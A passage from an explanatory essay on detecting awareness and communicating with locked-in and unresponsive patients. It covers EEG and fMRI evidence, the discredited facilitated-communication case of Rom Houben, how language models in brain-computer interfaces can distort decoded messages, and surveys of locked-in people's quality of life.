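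The recordings of all three patients failed a test of whether the trials were independent. Goldfine and colleagues then reanalysed the decoder's output without assuming independence and found no evidence that any of the three had done the task, though they did find such evidence in healthy volunteers. Imagining a movement normally weakens certain rhythms over the areas of the brain that control movement, and this showed clearly in the volunteers but not in the patients.

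Testing 16 people also raises the chance of a false positive. If each test had a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false positive would be 56%, but the chance of three or more would be only 4%. The number of tests is therefore not enough to explain the three positive results. Similar trials could explain them, because they raise the false-positive rate for each patient.

Weijer and colleagues, who include Cruse, reply that fMRI results partly corroborate the EEG findings. They add that the original method detected awareness in 75% of healthy people, while the critics' methods gave variable results on the same recordings, and that a method that misses awareness in healthy people could also miss it in patients. This is a good reason for caution about negative results, but it does not answer the reanalysis's concern about false positives, because a test that is good at detecting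 awareness can still produce them. The fMRI results are better evidence for the positive findings, though only for patients who had both tests.

The original group then tried a simpler task. Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, asked a man who had been diagnosed as vegetative for 12 years to try to move his left or right hand, with rest in between. They recorded from only four places on the scalp and reported that his brain rhythms changed reliably when he tried to move. Comparing attempts with rest lets researchers look for the change that healthy people show, which the critics had found missing from the earlier data. But the result concerns one patient and cannot validate the disputed findings for the three patients from 2011.

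### How common covert awareness is

The largest study so far, by Bodien and colleagues (2024), combined data from six centres and used fMRI, EEG or both. Of 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) showed a response in their brain activity. Earlier studies of patients diagnosed as vegetative found rates of 15% to 19%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the newer study also included patients with slight signs of awareness, and using two techniques can detect patients whom one would miss. Patients who reach a specialist centre are also not a random sample.

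The same study tested 112 patients who could visibly follow commands. Only 43 of them (38%) also responded in their brain activity, so the tests missed the rest. If the tests miss covertly aware patients as often, the true proportion must be well above a quarter, though any false positives would lower it. Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025) have since sought agreement among specialists on how to approach such patients. In *Consensus on covert awareness*, they used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers successive rounds of questions.

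### Why silence is not a "no"

A patient who gives no response may mean "no", but the session may also have failed for some other reason, such as the patient being asleep or the decoder missing the signal. In *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following*, nine of ten healthy people produced the expected activity when they imagined playing tennis, but none of the three patients who could follow commands at the bedside did. Three patients are very few, but the result is consistent with the larger study, which missed 69 of 112 patients.

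A negative result therefore changes the odds less than one might expect. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a patient can follow commands, and that the test detects 38% of those who can and never gives a false positive. After a negative result, the chance is still 29%. Gobert and colleagues similarly treat a failed interface as necessary but not sufficient evidence of impaired awareness in completely paralysed patients with ALS. One of their two patients still showed brain responses to instructions three months after the last successful communication.

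Some tests do not require the patient to perform a task. Graham describes a man who had been unresponsive for 16 years. While he watched a short film, his brain responded to the moments of suspense much as healthy viewers' brains did. A separate scan later confirmed that he was covertly aware. Watching a film does not let a patient answer yes or no, but a result like this is a strong reason not to mistake the patient's silence for indifference.

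A "no" counts as an answer only if the patient does something to give it. Nagels-Coune, Benitez-Andonegui and colleagues (2020), in *Brain-Based Binary Communication Using Spatiotemporal Features of fNIRS Responses*, had 18 healthy volunteers imagine drawing during one ten-second period for "yes" and imagine walking through their home during another for "no". If neither period shows activity, the person has not answered. But even after five repetitions of each answer, the decoder was right only 67% of the time with one measure of blood oxygen and 58% with another. Half the volunteers reached 83% on one measure or the other, but choosing the better of two results overstates accuracy, and each person answered only six questions.

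When rest counts as "no", what happens to a patient who cannot respond depends on how the question is worded. If the patient has to imagine tennis to say "stop", staff will take sleep as a wish to continue treatment, but if imagining tennis means "continue", they will take sleep as a wish to stop.

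## Whether the words are the patient's own

Control questions don't help when someone else in the room can supply the answers. If a helper who knows the patient's name holds the patient's hand at the keyboard, the typed name will be right even if the patient is asleep. This is the central problem with facilitated communication, a discredited method in which a helper, called a facilitator, supports the hand or arm of the person supposedly typing. The teacher Rosemary Crossley devised it for people with autism, cerebral palsy and other conditions that impair speech.

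### The case of Rom Houben

Rom Houben, a Belgian, was 20 when a car accident in 1983 deprived his brain of oxygen for several minutes. His doctors diagnosed a vegetative state. More than two decades later, the neurologist Steven Laureys scanned his brain in Liège and, as he recalls in Scientific American's *How Can We Tell If a Comatose Patient Is Conscious?*, "saw clear signs of consciousness". Attempts to set up a yes/no channel failed. Houben could press a switch with his right foot, but his muscles cramped and he struggled to lift the foot off.

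A speech therapist then stood behind him and supported his right hand while the index finger typed elaborate sentences on a screen. In November 2009 Der Spiegel published an interview in which he supposedly described the new diagnosis as "my second birth", a phrase that ABC News' *Words of Man Thought to be 'Vegetable' Were False* repeats. According to other reports, he was writing a book. Sceptics who watched the footage noticed that he hardly looked at the keyboard and that his eyes were sometimes closed.

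Laureys had tested the method and believed it worked. He had shown Houben his car keys, and the first word typed was "key". He told The Times that he had been alone with Houben when showing him objects, but in KPBS's *Story Of Book-Writing Coma Patient Debunked* (2010) he accepts that the helper may have been in the room and seen the keys. When he tried to repeat the test with the helper, the typed replies were refusals such as "You don't trust me".

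In early 2010 Laureys's team ran a stricter test with a different helper. While she was out of the room, they spoke a word to Houben or showed him one of 15 objects. She then returned and supported his hand so that he could type what it was. He got none right, according to Dworschak (2010), in *Rettung für die Verschütteten*. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, since someone who could convey even one object in four would miss all 15 only about one time in 75. The team also spread the tests over several weeks, because patients with severe brain injuries sleep a lot and can be delirious.

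Members of SKEPP, a Belgian sceptics' group, ran their own tests on 4 February and described them in Skeptical Inquirer (2010). With the helper outside, they showed Houben a printed word and read it aloud several times. When she returned, he typed a real word, but the wrong one. The same happened with a drawing. They then hid the keyboard from the helper midway through an answer, and the typing turned to gibberish and soon stopped. SKEPP campaigns against methods like this, but Laureys's team reached the same result.

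These tests show that Houben did not write the messages, but he may still have been conscious, because a fully conscious man who could not control his arm would fail them too. Dworschak reports that Houben lacked the strength and control to steer his hand to a letter, and that the researchers were still fairly sure he was conscious because his brain activity differed little from a healthy person's. Following commands in a scanner would have been stronger evidence, but his spasms prevented this. Skeptical Inquirer points out that, if he was conscious, he had to listen to messages in his name without being able to protest.

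### How a sincere helper can write the message

Laureys thinks the original helper typed her own words without realising it. The helper still believed in the method after the failed tests, arguing that the messages often contained things she did not know. In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) studied how an honest person could make such a mistake. They distinguished between producing an answer and attributing it to someone else.

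To study the first, they asked 64 students to answer yes/no questions at random. Random answers to the 20 easy questions, such as whether a triangle has three sides, should have been right half the time, but the students got 82% right. They got 54% of the hard questions right. In a second experiment, paying students to answer more randomly did not help. People who know an answer evidently find it difficult to stop that knowledge from influencing their finger movements.

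For the second, 19 students acted as helpers. Each rested two fingers on a "yes" and a "no" key, and a partner placed two fingers on top. The students' task was to sense which key the partner wanted to press. The partner was working for the researchers and heard no questions, but each student believed that both of them could hear the questions through headphones. The students still answered 87% of the easy questions correctly, and on average they gave the partner 36% of the credit. Six of the 19 thought the partner had influenced the answers more than they themselves had.

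Belief in the method strengthened this illusion. In another experiment, students who watched a film promoting facilitated communication gave the partner 41% of the credit, compared with 24% among those who watched a film debunking it. The films did not affect how many questions the students answered correctly. A sceptical helper may therefore influence the answers as much as a believer does.

Wegner and colleagues argue that people infer which actions are their own from clues, including what they were thinking, what they can see, and who else could have acted. Sensations from one's own fingers are a weak clue, and when another person's hand is on the same key, that person may have pressed it. The experiments involved students pressing two keys, which is very different from typing whole sentences for months. But a real helper also has far more information to draw on, such as what the patient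 did that day and what the family hopes to hear. Some helpers admit to typing the first letters of a word to get the patient started, or to finishing a sentence once they have the gist.

### Testing who wrote it

A message-passing test gives the patient information that the helper does not have. In the most informative version, the helper also gets information that the patient lacks. Suppose the patient sees an apple and the helper, without knowing this, sees a shoe:

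| What appears on the screen | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "Apple" | The patient wrote it |
| "Shoe" | The helper wrote it |
| Another word, or nothing | The patient did not get the message across, for whatever reason |

A single unprompted "apple" is much stronger evidence than a correct "yes", because the helper might have guessed thousands of other words. A few trials can therefore show whether the words are the patient's own, if nobody has told the helper which objects are in use.

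In 1993 Wheeler and colleagues used headphones to ask helpers and clients different questions, and the answers matched the helpers' questions. In other studies, clients saw objects or received messages while the helper was away, and could not describe them afterwards. *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence* (Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, 2018) covers 18 papers, none of which tested authorship. Three analysed the typed messages assuming that the disabled person had written them, and the other 15 were commentaries, all but one critical. At least 19 professional and advocacy organisations warn against facilitated communication, which has led to false allegations of sexual abuse.

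In newer variants, the helper holds up a letter board and prompts the person without touching their hand. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports on a forthcoming review by Ralf Schlosser and colleagues, who found 5,856 publications that mentioned these variants and none that tested authorship adequately. One message-passing study, due to appear in 2018, found no evidence of authentic communication, but the mother who acted as helper withdrew her consent before publication.

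Defenders of the newer variants object that message-passing tests are unethical and make people too anxious to pass. Anxiety could explain why someone types nothing or the wrong word, but not why the answers in the headphone study matched questions that only the helper had heard. The psychologist Vikram Jaswal also argues that Schlosser's criteria are too narrow because they exclude eye-tracking studies, including his own from 2020, which he says shows that the participants were spelling their own thoughts. Such a study can show that people look at letters before pointing to them, but the helper's movements or prompts may be guiding where they look. It would be far better evidence if a person went on to spell with nobody holding the board. David Amaral, a psychiatry professor who edits an autism journal, thinks some autistic people may benefit, especially those who become independent spellers,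 and considers message passing a reasonable way to find them.

Most of these studies involved people with autism or other developmental disabilities. Locked-in patients are much more likely to be able to spell, but the method's main fault is the helper's influence, which does not depend on the diagnosis. Dworschak reports that another of Laureys's paralysed patients answered control questions correctly 15 times with a helper. That would be impressive if the helper could not have known the answers, but Skeptical Inquirer says Laureys refused to give details. If this patient could direct a hand, a therapist should look for a switch or sensor that could detect the movement without a helper.

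### Partners who guess and questions nobody asks

When a partner reads out letters and waits for a blink, the patient chooses with a movement that other people can see, which distinguishes this method from facilitated communication. The partner can still influence what the patient says. After the letters W, A, T, a partner may guess "water" when the patient wants to watch television. The patient can refuse the guess, but each refusal takes effort, and a tired patient may accept a guess that is only close to what they meant. To check for this, partners can occasionally offer an obviously wrong guess and see whether the patient rejects it.

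Readers also have to repair misspelled messages. The completely locked-in man's request to hear a Tool album was a jumble of letters, and knowing what music he might like helped readers decipher it. A mistake there would only have meant playing the wrong album. For a message about treatment, two people should each write down their interpretation before discussing it, then read both back to the patient.

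With a yes/no channel, the partner chooses all the words. In the retracted near-infrared study, the researchers wrote the sentence "I love to live". Even genuine "yes" answers would have shown only that patients agreed with it, not that they would have put it that way or raised the subject. Leading questions make this worse. "You're comfortable, aren't you?" invites a "yes", and a nurse who gets one has no reason to ask anything else. "Are you in pain?" is better, especially if the nurse follows a "yes" by naming parts of the body. A partner discussing treatment can offer options one at a time, such as continuing, stopping or deciding later, and end with "Is there something else you want to talk about?"

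Locked-in patients may leave even important things unsaid, including that they are in pain. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, Bonin, Delsemme and colleagues (2022) analysed replies from 51 members of ALIS. Of these, 25 (49%) had been in pain in the previous two weeks, typically at about 6 on a scale of 0 to 10. For 23 of them, the pain had lasted more than three months. Of those in pain, 52% had not told clinical staff, although most patients in the survey could use an alphabet code. Bonin and colleagues suggest that spelling demands too much concentration from someone in acute pain. They recommend that every clinical team agree on a specific signal for pain.

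The survey does not show how often staff had asked, so we cannot distinguish patients who were never asked from those who chose not to answer. Only 17% of the 300 people contacted are in the analysis, and people in pain may have been more willing to reply. Partners may have influenced the answers too. Of the 25 patients in pain, 18 had help filling in the survey, ten from a relative and eight from someone else, usually a professional such as a psychologist or an occupational therapist. A patient might hesitate to complain about staff when one of them is helping with the answers.

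### When software finishes the sentence

A language model in a speech interface works like a partner who guesses words. It weighs how well each possible sentence fits the brain signals against how likely people are to say it. Suppose a patient tries to say "Call my daughter", and the signals fit "daughter" twice as well as "doctor". If the model rates "doctor" five times as likely in that sentence, the screen will show "Call my doctor". Word prediction on a keyboard has a similar effect when someone saves effort by accepting a suggested word that is close to what they meant.

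The most dangerous errors are small ones that reverse the meaning. Here is an invented example. A patient tries to say "I would not like to stop treatment". The signals fit this sentence four times as well as "I would like to stop treatment", but the language model treats the version without "not" as 20 times as likely, because people say "I would like" far more often than "I would not like". The odds are then:

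- With "not": 4 × 1 = 4
- Without "not": 1 × 20 = 20

The system displays "I would like to stop treatment" and gives it a probability of 20/24, or 83%. Six of the seven words are right, so a researcher counting words would record an accuracy of 86%. If the patient repeats the sentence and the signals are equally clear, the system makes the same mistake. Combining the attempts would help, because each attempt adds evidence from the brain, while the model's prior odds should count only once. After three attempts, the odds would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 20 in favour of the sentence with "not".

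Abbreviations create a similar risk. A user of the gaze-typing program that expands initials into sentences would type "iwnltst" for "I would not like to stop treatment", but the same letters fit "I would now like to stop treatment". The user should notice the difference when choosing between the suggestions, though the two sentences differ by only one letter.

In *From Neurons to Conversation*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn that a strong language model can hide decoding errors behind plausible text. They want researchers to report how well a system performs without the model, so that readers can tell how much of the output comes from the brain. They also regard a system as a "co-author" if it paraphrases, predicts what comes next or chooses the tone of voice.

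Users may mind having a co-author on some occasions and not on others. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), a study of AI-generated voices for people who use communication aids, describes fears among users and practitioners that AI makes everyone sound alike and blurs the line between the user's words and the system's. It also cites an earlier finding that users accept less control when they want to make a joke before the moment passes. A joke that is slightly off does little harm, so a patient might reasonably accept the same help in casual conversation and refuse it when discussing a ventilator.

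Asking users whether a text feels like theirs is not a reliable check. *I, Robot?* (2025), which explores a communication aid trained on one user's own past messages, cites research showing that people often do not feel they own AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors. *Authorship Drift* (2026) notes that people's claims of authorship can differ from how much they contributed, and measures both. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) examines whether matching a writer's style changes their sense of ownership. The last two papers concern ordinary writing with AI, not patients. If a model is trained on a patient's old messages, its mistakes might be especially hard to spot because they would sound like the patient. The model might also favour what the patient used to want over what they want now.

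### Checking a message before acting on it

The simplest safeguard is to let the patient approve each sentence before anyone else hears it. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) recommends this, together with a live display of the decoded text. Harrell's system already works this way. A patient who cannot see the screen would have to hear the sentence and accept or reject it, preferably with a different signal from the one that produced it. Even a careful user can still overlook a missing "not" in a sentence that otherwise looks right.

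Khajehnejad and colleagues suggest that the interface could also mark which words the brain signals support and which the model supplied, let the user undo a mistake quickly, and withhold its output when confidence is low. Messages with serious consequences call for extra caution. In the invented example, a system that required 90% confidence would have withheld the wrong sentence instead of displaying it. Such a threshold works only if the stated confidence is realistic, which researchers have to test. Carers should also be able to see the raw output and the runner-up sentences, since a close second with the opposite meaning is a reason to ask the patient again.

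Message passing can test software as well as people. The patient copies sentences from a screen, and the decoder's language model, like the helper who left the room, has no access to them. But if all the sentences are ordinary, the model can do well by guessing. The test should include unlikely sentences, and pairs that differ only by a "not", to show how often the model's predictions override the patient's input.

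Reversing the wording can catch a missing "not" as well. If the partner asks whether treatment should continue, a patient whose message lost its "not" will answer "yes". A message that avoids "not", such as "keep treating me", is safer still. It is also shorter. At about one character a minute, the completely locked-in man would need around half an hour to spell the original sentence and about half that for "keep treating me".

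## What locked-in people say about their lives

On some of the questionnaires that doctors use to measure quality of life, a locked-in person can score as worse off than dead. Svernling and colleagues gave one of them, the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, to the four people they followed up in Sweden. A formula converts the answers into a number, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state no better than death. Three of the four people scored below zero, but three also reported a good quality of life, so at least two of those who reported a good quality of life had scores below zero.

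Formulas like this usually come from surveys in which healthy people imagine an illness and say how much they would give up to avoid it. To learn what locked-in people themselves think, researchers need to ask them without deciding in advance which abilities matter.

### A scale anchored in the patient's own past

Several studies have used the Anamnestic Comparative Self-Assessment (ACSA), which asks patients to compare their present life with their own memories:

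1. The patient recalls the best period of their life before they became locked in. This counts as +5.
2. They recall the worst period of their whole life. This counts as −5.
3. They say where their life is now, between the two.

Suppose a woman's best time was the year she opened a restaurant and her worst was the year her brother died. If she answers +2, she rates her life now as closer to the first than to the second, without being asked about physical abilities such as climbing stairs. The scale also suits a narrow channel, because four yes/no answers are enough to pick out one of its 11 possible ratings. An error in the first of the four could make a happy patient appear unhappy, so the partner should read the final number back.

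Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, chose the ACSA because patients filling in an ordinary scale may compare themselves with other patients, or silently add "given the circumstances". This is less likely when patients rate their present lives against their own best and worst periods, but their memories of those periods can distort the scores. People with paraplegia tend to remember their past as happier than other people remember theirs, and if locked-in people do the same, their present lives will score too low. Scores may also be too high if a patient's worst period was the first weeks of the paralysis, since almost anything later will look good beside it. And because each person has different anchors, a patient who answers +3 does not necessarily have a better life than one who answers +1.

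### Two surveys of the French association

In January 2008, Bruno and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 168 members of ALIS, to be filled in with the help of a relative or carer. They received 91 replies, but 26 people left out some or all of the quality-of-life questions, so the analysis covers 65 people. All had become locked in through damage to the blood supply of the brainstem at least a year earlier, and the median time since then was eight years. Many could communicate by more than blinking, since 55% had recovered some speech and 70% some limb movement.

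Of the 65, 47 rated their lives at 0 or above, with a median of +3, and Bruno and colleagues counted them as happy. The other 18 gave ratings below zero, with a median of −4. The newspapers reported that most locked-in people are happy, but the proportion depends on whom one counts:

| Group | People | Share who are known to be happy |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed | 65 | 72% |
| Replied | 91 | 52% |
| Invited | 168 | 28% |

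Nobody knows how the other 103 people would have answered. The share of happy people among all those invited could be anywhere from 28%, if all 103 were unhappy, to 89%, if all were happy. A majority of those invited would be happy if at least 38 of the 103, or 37%, were. That is well below the rate among those who answered, so a happy majority is plausible. But people who skipped the quality-of-life questions had less education and more pain than those who answered them, and both are associated with lower satisfaction.

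The share of people counted as happy also depends on the cut-off between happy and unhappy. Julian Savulescu, an Oxford philosopher, quotes press figures on the blog Practical Ethics according to which 17 people felt as well, or almost as well, as in their happiest times, and another 21 gave lower but still positive ratings. The remaining nine of the 47 must have chosen 0, halfway between the best and worst times of their lives. So only 38 of the 65, or 58%, gave a positive rating.

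The happy patients were not leading normal lives. On an index of how far people had returned to normal living, 51% of the whole group reported severe restrictions, and only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important. But 82% were comfortable with their personal relationships. The happy and unhappy groups did not differ in income, education, religion or whether they lived with a partner. The happy patients had been locked in for longer and were less anxious, and more of them had recovered some speech.

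*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) followed members of the same association over six years. In 2007, 67 of the 197 people sent questionnaires returned them. Patients answered through their own electronic devices or with a carer's help. The 46 who completed the ACSA had a median score of +1.5. In 2013, 39 of the 67 replied again, and the median was +3.

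The two groups were not the same, so the rise in the median does not mean that people became happier. Only 30 people gave a rating both times. Of these, 11 had improved, 10 had stayed the same and nine had got worse. The finding that 70% were stable or better is therefore based on 21 of the 197 people originally contacted. It is also not independent support for Bruno's results, since both teams recruited through ALIS within about a year of each other and many people probably took part in both studies.

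Physical decline had no clear effect on patients' ratings. During the six years, 11 of the 39 developed chronic pain or came to need a feeding tube, a tracheostomy or a urinary catheter. Their average rating in 2013 was 0.8, compared with 1.6 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

In 2013, people who used a yes/no code gave a median rating of +2, compared with +3 for those who did not. Code users may have been less happy because they could only answer other people's questions, but the difference was no longer significant once Rousseau and colleagues took suicidal thoughts into account. Users of electronic devices also gave somewhat lower ratings than non-users, but not significantly so. Perhaps the people who needed neither a code nor a device could speak again.

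### Surveys of people with ALS

For *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (2019), Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues visited 19 locked-in people with ALS at their homes in Poland. The interviewer read each question aloud and showed it on a tablet. Nine patients answered with an eye tracker, six by blinking, and three with both; one could still speak a little. Interviews took three to four hours, with breaks.

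Eleven of the 19 rated their lives above zero on the ACSA and eight below, with a median of +1. Five had clinically relevant depression, and nine more had milder low mood. The median score was 4.5 on a list of 20 true-or-false statements about wanting to die sooner. Two patients scored at least 10, the threshold for a serious wish to die sooner.

The five patients who scored zero for physical function all rated their lives positively, and none had clinically relevant depression. However, five patients picked at random from the 19 would all have positive ratings about one time in 25. The team also tested many associations without correcting for how many it tested, so this pattern may well be due to chance.

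Seventeen of the patients had a tracheostomy for ventilation, and all 17 said they would choose it again. Twelve of them had received it in an emergency, and seven of those had known nothing about it beforehand. The well-being of these 12 did not differ from that of the five who had planned it, though the groups are very small. This makes it less likely that the patients were content because they had chosen ventilation, as one might suspect in other groups. However, they may have come to endorse ventilation because Polish law gave them no way to stop it.

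Earlier research on ALS, some of it by Dorothée Lulé, who also worked on the Polish study, found that people can lose movement without losing well-being. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues summarise this research as showing that some patients' well-being falls shortly after diagnosis, and that adapting takes time and strong social support. People whose disease progresses fast usually adapt less well.

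In *Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state* (2022), the German team of Aust, Linse and colleagues took the most care to keep other people from influencing patients' answers. Fifteen patients completed the questionnaires by gaze while a second researcher interviewed their partners in a different room. The patients' median rating was 4 on a single scale from 0 (worst possible quality of life) to 10 (best possible). But their median was 66 out of 100 on a second measure, for which each patient chose the five areas of life that mattered most to them and rated their satisfaction with each. The Polish patients had the same median on that measure.

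The same people can therefore appear fairly content or rather discontented, depending on the question. People who have shifted their attention to what they can still enjoy tend to score higher on the five-area measure. Patients who chose family as one of the five areas were typically 90% satisfied with it, and those who chose marriage or partnership were typically 100% satisfied. Satisfaction with physical health was around 50%. When giving a single overall rating, patients can also count everything they have lost.

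### Thoughts of death and the wish to die

Reports on how many locked-in people want to die differ widely. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviewed 13 studies, which together used 17 questionnaires, and gives a range of 27% to 68% for thoughts of suicide or euthanasia. Bruno and colleagues report a wish for euthanasia in only 7%. Much of the gap comes from the difference between having thought about death and wanting it now.

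| Group | What they reported about dying | What they reported about treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Bruno and colleagues, 2008 | 4 of 59 wished for euthanasia | 58% did not want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest |
| Rousseau and colleagues, 2007 | 27% had suicidal thoughts; 2 people wished for euthanasia | 67% wanted resuscitation if they needed it |
| Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues | 2 of 19 had a serious wish to die sooner | 17 of 19 would choose a tracheostomy and feeding tube again |
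| Seven long-term survivors in an older study that Bruno and colleagues cite | 4 had suicidal thoughts | All 7 wanted life-sustaining treatment |

With only four people out of 59, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16%, even if those who answered were typical. Euthanasia was also illegal in France, which may have discouraged some people from saying they wanted it.

The answers about resuscitation are harder to interpret. In Bruno's survey, only half of the happy patients and 14% of the unhappy ones wanted it. Bruno and colleagues admit that this complicates the claim that the first group is happy. But a person can enjoy life and still not want doctors to restart their heart, perhaps because they fear further brain damage or because a sudden death seems better than most alternatives. Without answers from healthy people of the same age, we cannot tell how unusual these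 patients' answers were.

Oddly, 42% of people in one ALIS sample wanted resuscitation and 67% in another, though the samples were only about a year apart. The samples may have included different people, or respondents may have understood the two questions differently. Individuals also change their minds. Of 23 people who wanted resuscitation in 2007, only 15 still did in 2013. One person who wished for euthanasia in 2007 no longer did by 2013.

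### Who is missing from the surveys

People who feel wretched may be less willing to spend hours answering a questionnaire with their eyes. Membership of an association also suggests a stable condition and some contact with the world. The Polish team emailed 103 carers and heard about 25 patients, so a carer who ignored the email could keep a patient out of the study. Communication proved impossible with two of the 25. We cannot learn how people feel in the complete locked-in state from these surveys or from the retracted near-infrared answers.

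Surveys also miss patients who have died. Bruno and colleagues found that patients who had been locked in for longer were happier, which could mean that people adapt with time. They point out that it could also mean that unhappy patients die earlier, perhaps because they are more prone to complications, their doctors treat these less vigorously, or they more often decide to end treatment. If half of all patients were happy from the start and nobody's mood ever changed, but unhappy patients died sooner, a survey would still find more happiness among those who had been locked in the longest.

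For ALS, these surveys have a further selection bias because they mainly cover people who have had a tracheostomy, and few people with ALS in Europe ever have one. Those who refused ventilation because they dreaded being locked in have died, so no one can know whether they would have adapted.

In both groups, Bruno's stroke patients and the Polish ALS patients, 58% gave a positive rating. One might expect the groups to differ, since people often regain some movement after a stroke but keep losing it with ALS. Bruno and colleagues reported that 72% of their patients were happy, but they included ratings of 0, which no Polish patient gave. The close agreement is partly luck, since the Polish figure is based on 11 of 19 patients and is compatible with a true share anywhere from a third to four-fifths.

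Carers who help with the answers can bias them in either direction. A patient may hesitate to tell the wife holding his letter board that his life is miserable. Bruno and colleagues advised helpers in writing not to influence the answers, but still think that most of the biases in their survey made patients look happier than they were. A carer who fills in what they assume the patient feels may instead make the patient look unhappier. In the Swedish study, relatives or assistants gave some of the answers, and the patient then confirmed them. The German patients, who answered alone, gave a rather low overall rating, but they had a different disease from the French patients and used a different scale, so we can't tell from comparing the two groups how much helpers raised the French scores.

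### What outsiders expect

*A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end-of-life issues* (Demertzi, Jox and colleagues, 2014) questioned 3,332 people from 33 countries at medical and scientific meetings. A third were physicians, and almost half were not clinicians, many of them students or school pupils. Asked whether doctors can stop treating patients with chronic locked-in syndrome, 74% said no, but 55% would not want to be kept alive if they were locked in themselves. Fifty-nine percent thought that being locked in was worse for the patient than being in a vegetative or minimally conscious state.

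The first two answers are compatible. The question about patients did not specify whether the patient wanted treatment to stop, and someone who would refuse a ventilator can still object to others switching it off for a conscious person. A Chinese survey, *Ethics of life-sustaining treatment in locked-in syndrome* (2020), also found that most respondents opposed stopping treatment, but found no such split between what they thought right for patients and what they would want for themselves. It suggests this may be because people in China are less individualistic, but the survey could not test that.

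The gap between the 55% of outsiders who would rather die and the 7% of patients who wanted euthanasia exaggerates their disagreement, because not wanting to be kept alive is closer to refusing treatment than to requesting euthanasia. The nearest figure for patients is the 58% who did not want resuscitation, which is similar to the outsiders' figure, though the resuscitation question was about a future emergency. Outsiders and patients seem to differ more clearly on how bad daily life is than on whether doctors should always prolong life.

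People who live with a patient also misjudge how the patient feels. The Polish carers, mostly partners, thought the patients were more depressed than the patients said they were. They also gave lower estimates of the patients' quality of life than the patients did, but this difference was not statistically significant. The paper's summary nevertheless says that carers significantly underestimated well-being.

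On the five-area measure, eight of the German partners rated the patient's quality of life too low and six too high, so the partners' average was close to the patients' own. The underestimated patients had a median score of 78, and the overestimated patients had a median of 45. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a partner who guessed 60 for everyone would underestimate every patient above 60 and overestimate every patient below it. On the single scale, partners tended to give higher ratings to patients who rated themselves higher, but the correlation of 0.64 is too weak for a partner's estimate to stand in for a patient's answer.

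Doctors often consult relatives about starting or ending ventilation, so partners' errors can lead to a patient's death or prolong their suffering. Families who overestimate a patient's quality of life have attracted less attention than those who underestimate it. Patients misjudge their partners too. Ten of the 15 German patients rated their partner's quality of life higher than the partner did. Seven of the partners had moderate or severe anxiety, compared with one of the patients.

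The neuroscientist Adrian Owen concluded from Bruno's survey that we "cannot, and should not, presume to know" what life is like for locked-in patients (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to study published in BMJ Open*). This applies just as much to people who have read that most locked-in patients are happy and assume that the patient in front of them must be.

### Whether adapted contentment is good evidence

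Sociologists call it the "disability paradox" when people with severe disabilities report a good quality of life. One explanation is response shift, a change in how a person judges their life after illness or injury. It can take three forms, here with invented examples:

- **Recalibration:** the person's standard changes. A bad day used to mean missing a train, and now it means choking.
- **Reprioritisation:** different things matter. The person cares less about sport and more about hearing their children talk.
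- **Reconceptualisation:** a word takes on a new meaning. Independence used to mean dressing oneself, and now it means choosing one's clothes.

These forms differ in what a higher rating means. If only the standard has changed, a patient may give a higher rating although their life is no better by any measure they used before. If their priorities have changed, their life may really be going better, because they now have more of what they care about. The ACSA partly protects against recalibration by tying both ends of the scale to remembered periods. But those memories can still change, and the ACSA cannot distinguish the other two forms from a real improvement in circumstances.

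Bruno and colleagues report that some writers reject the idea of a paradox. These writers think researchers should take disabled people's ratings at face value, even when they mean "good, given the circumstances", because a healthy person who is content with life also judges it by what seems possible to them.

A commenter beneath Savulescu's post, who other readers believe is Savulescu himself, argues the opposite. The commenter says that a life is good partly because it contains things such as deep relationships, achievement, beauty and engagement with the world. Because people can adapt to terrible circumstances, they may feel content with a life that contains very little of this. On this view, they would be wrong about how well their life is going, or would at least be leaving something out.

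Two readers replied that this argument is circular, because it rejects the view that feelings decide how good a life is by assuming that a life can be bad without feeling bad. One of them also asked how anyone would know what belongs on the list, and what would follow if it included being able to speak and move one's limbs. The charge of circularity is only partly fair. Many people would not want to be happy because they were deceived, which is some reason to think that feelings are not all that matters. The second objection is serious, because healthy people would write the list, and they have a poor record of guessing what locked-in people value.

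Even if we accept the list, the French survey does not prove that locked-in lives go badly. Most respondents were comfortable with their relationships, the first item on the list. Few spent most of the day on anything they considered important, so they did badly on achievement. A wheelchair or a better means of communication could change that, so a patient's contentment is no reason to stop offering these aids.

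A change in a person's values also raises the question of whether their earlier or current standards should count. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which are a person's convictions about what makes a life worthwhile. On his view, if someone can no longer form such convictions, the ones they held earlier still count. Graham (2020), in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, objects that patients with covert awareness may still have values, and that these may differ from their old ones. He wants those who decide for them to consider how they are likely to experience life now. The case for relying on current values is stronger for a locked-in patient who can answer, because nobody has to guess what they are. A man who once thought that life without tennis would be pointless,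 and who now enjoys his daughter's visits, has changed his mind as people do after other great changes.

A patient's own rating is therefore the best evidence of whether their life is worth living to them. It is more convincing when their other answers fit it, as when the Polish patients said they would choose ventilation again. But some of the happy French patients did not want resuscitation, so a rating is no substitute for asking patients about specific decisions.

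### The unhappy minority

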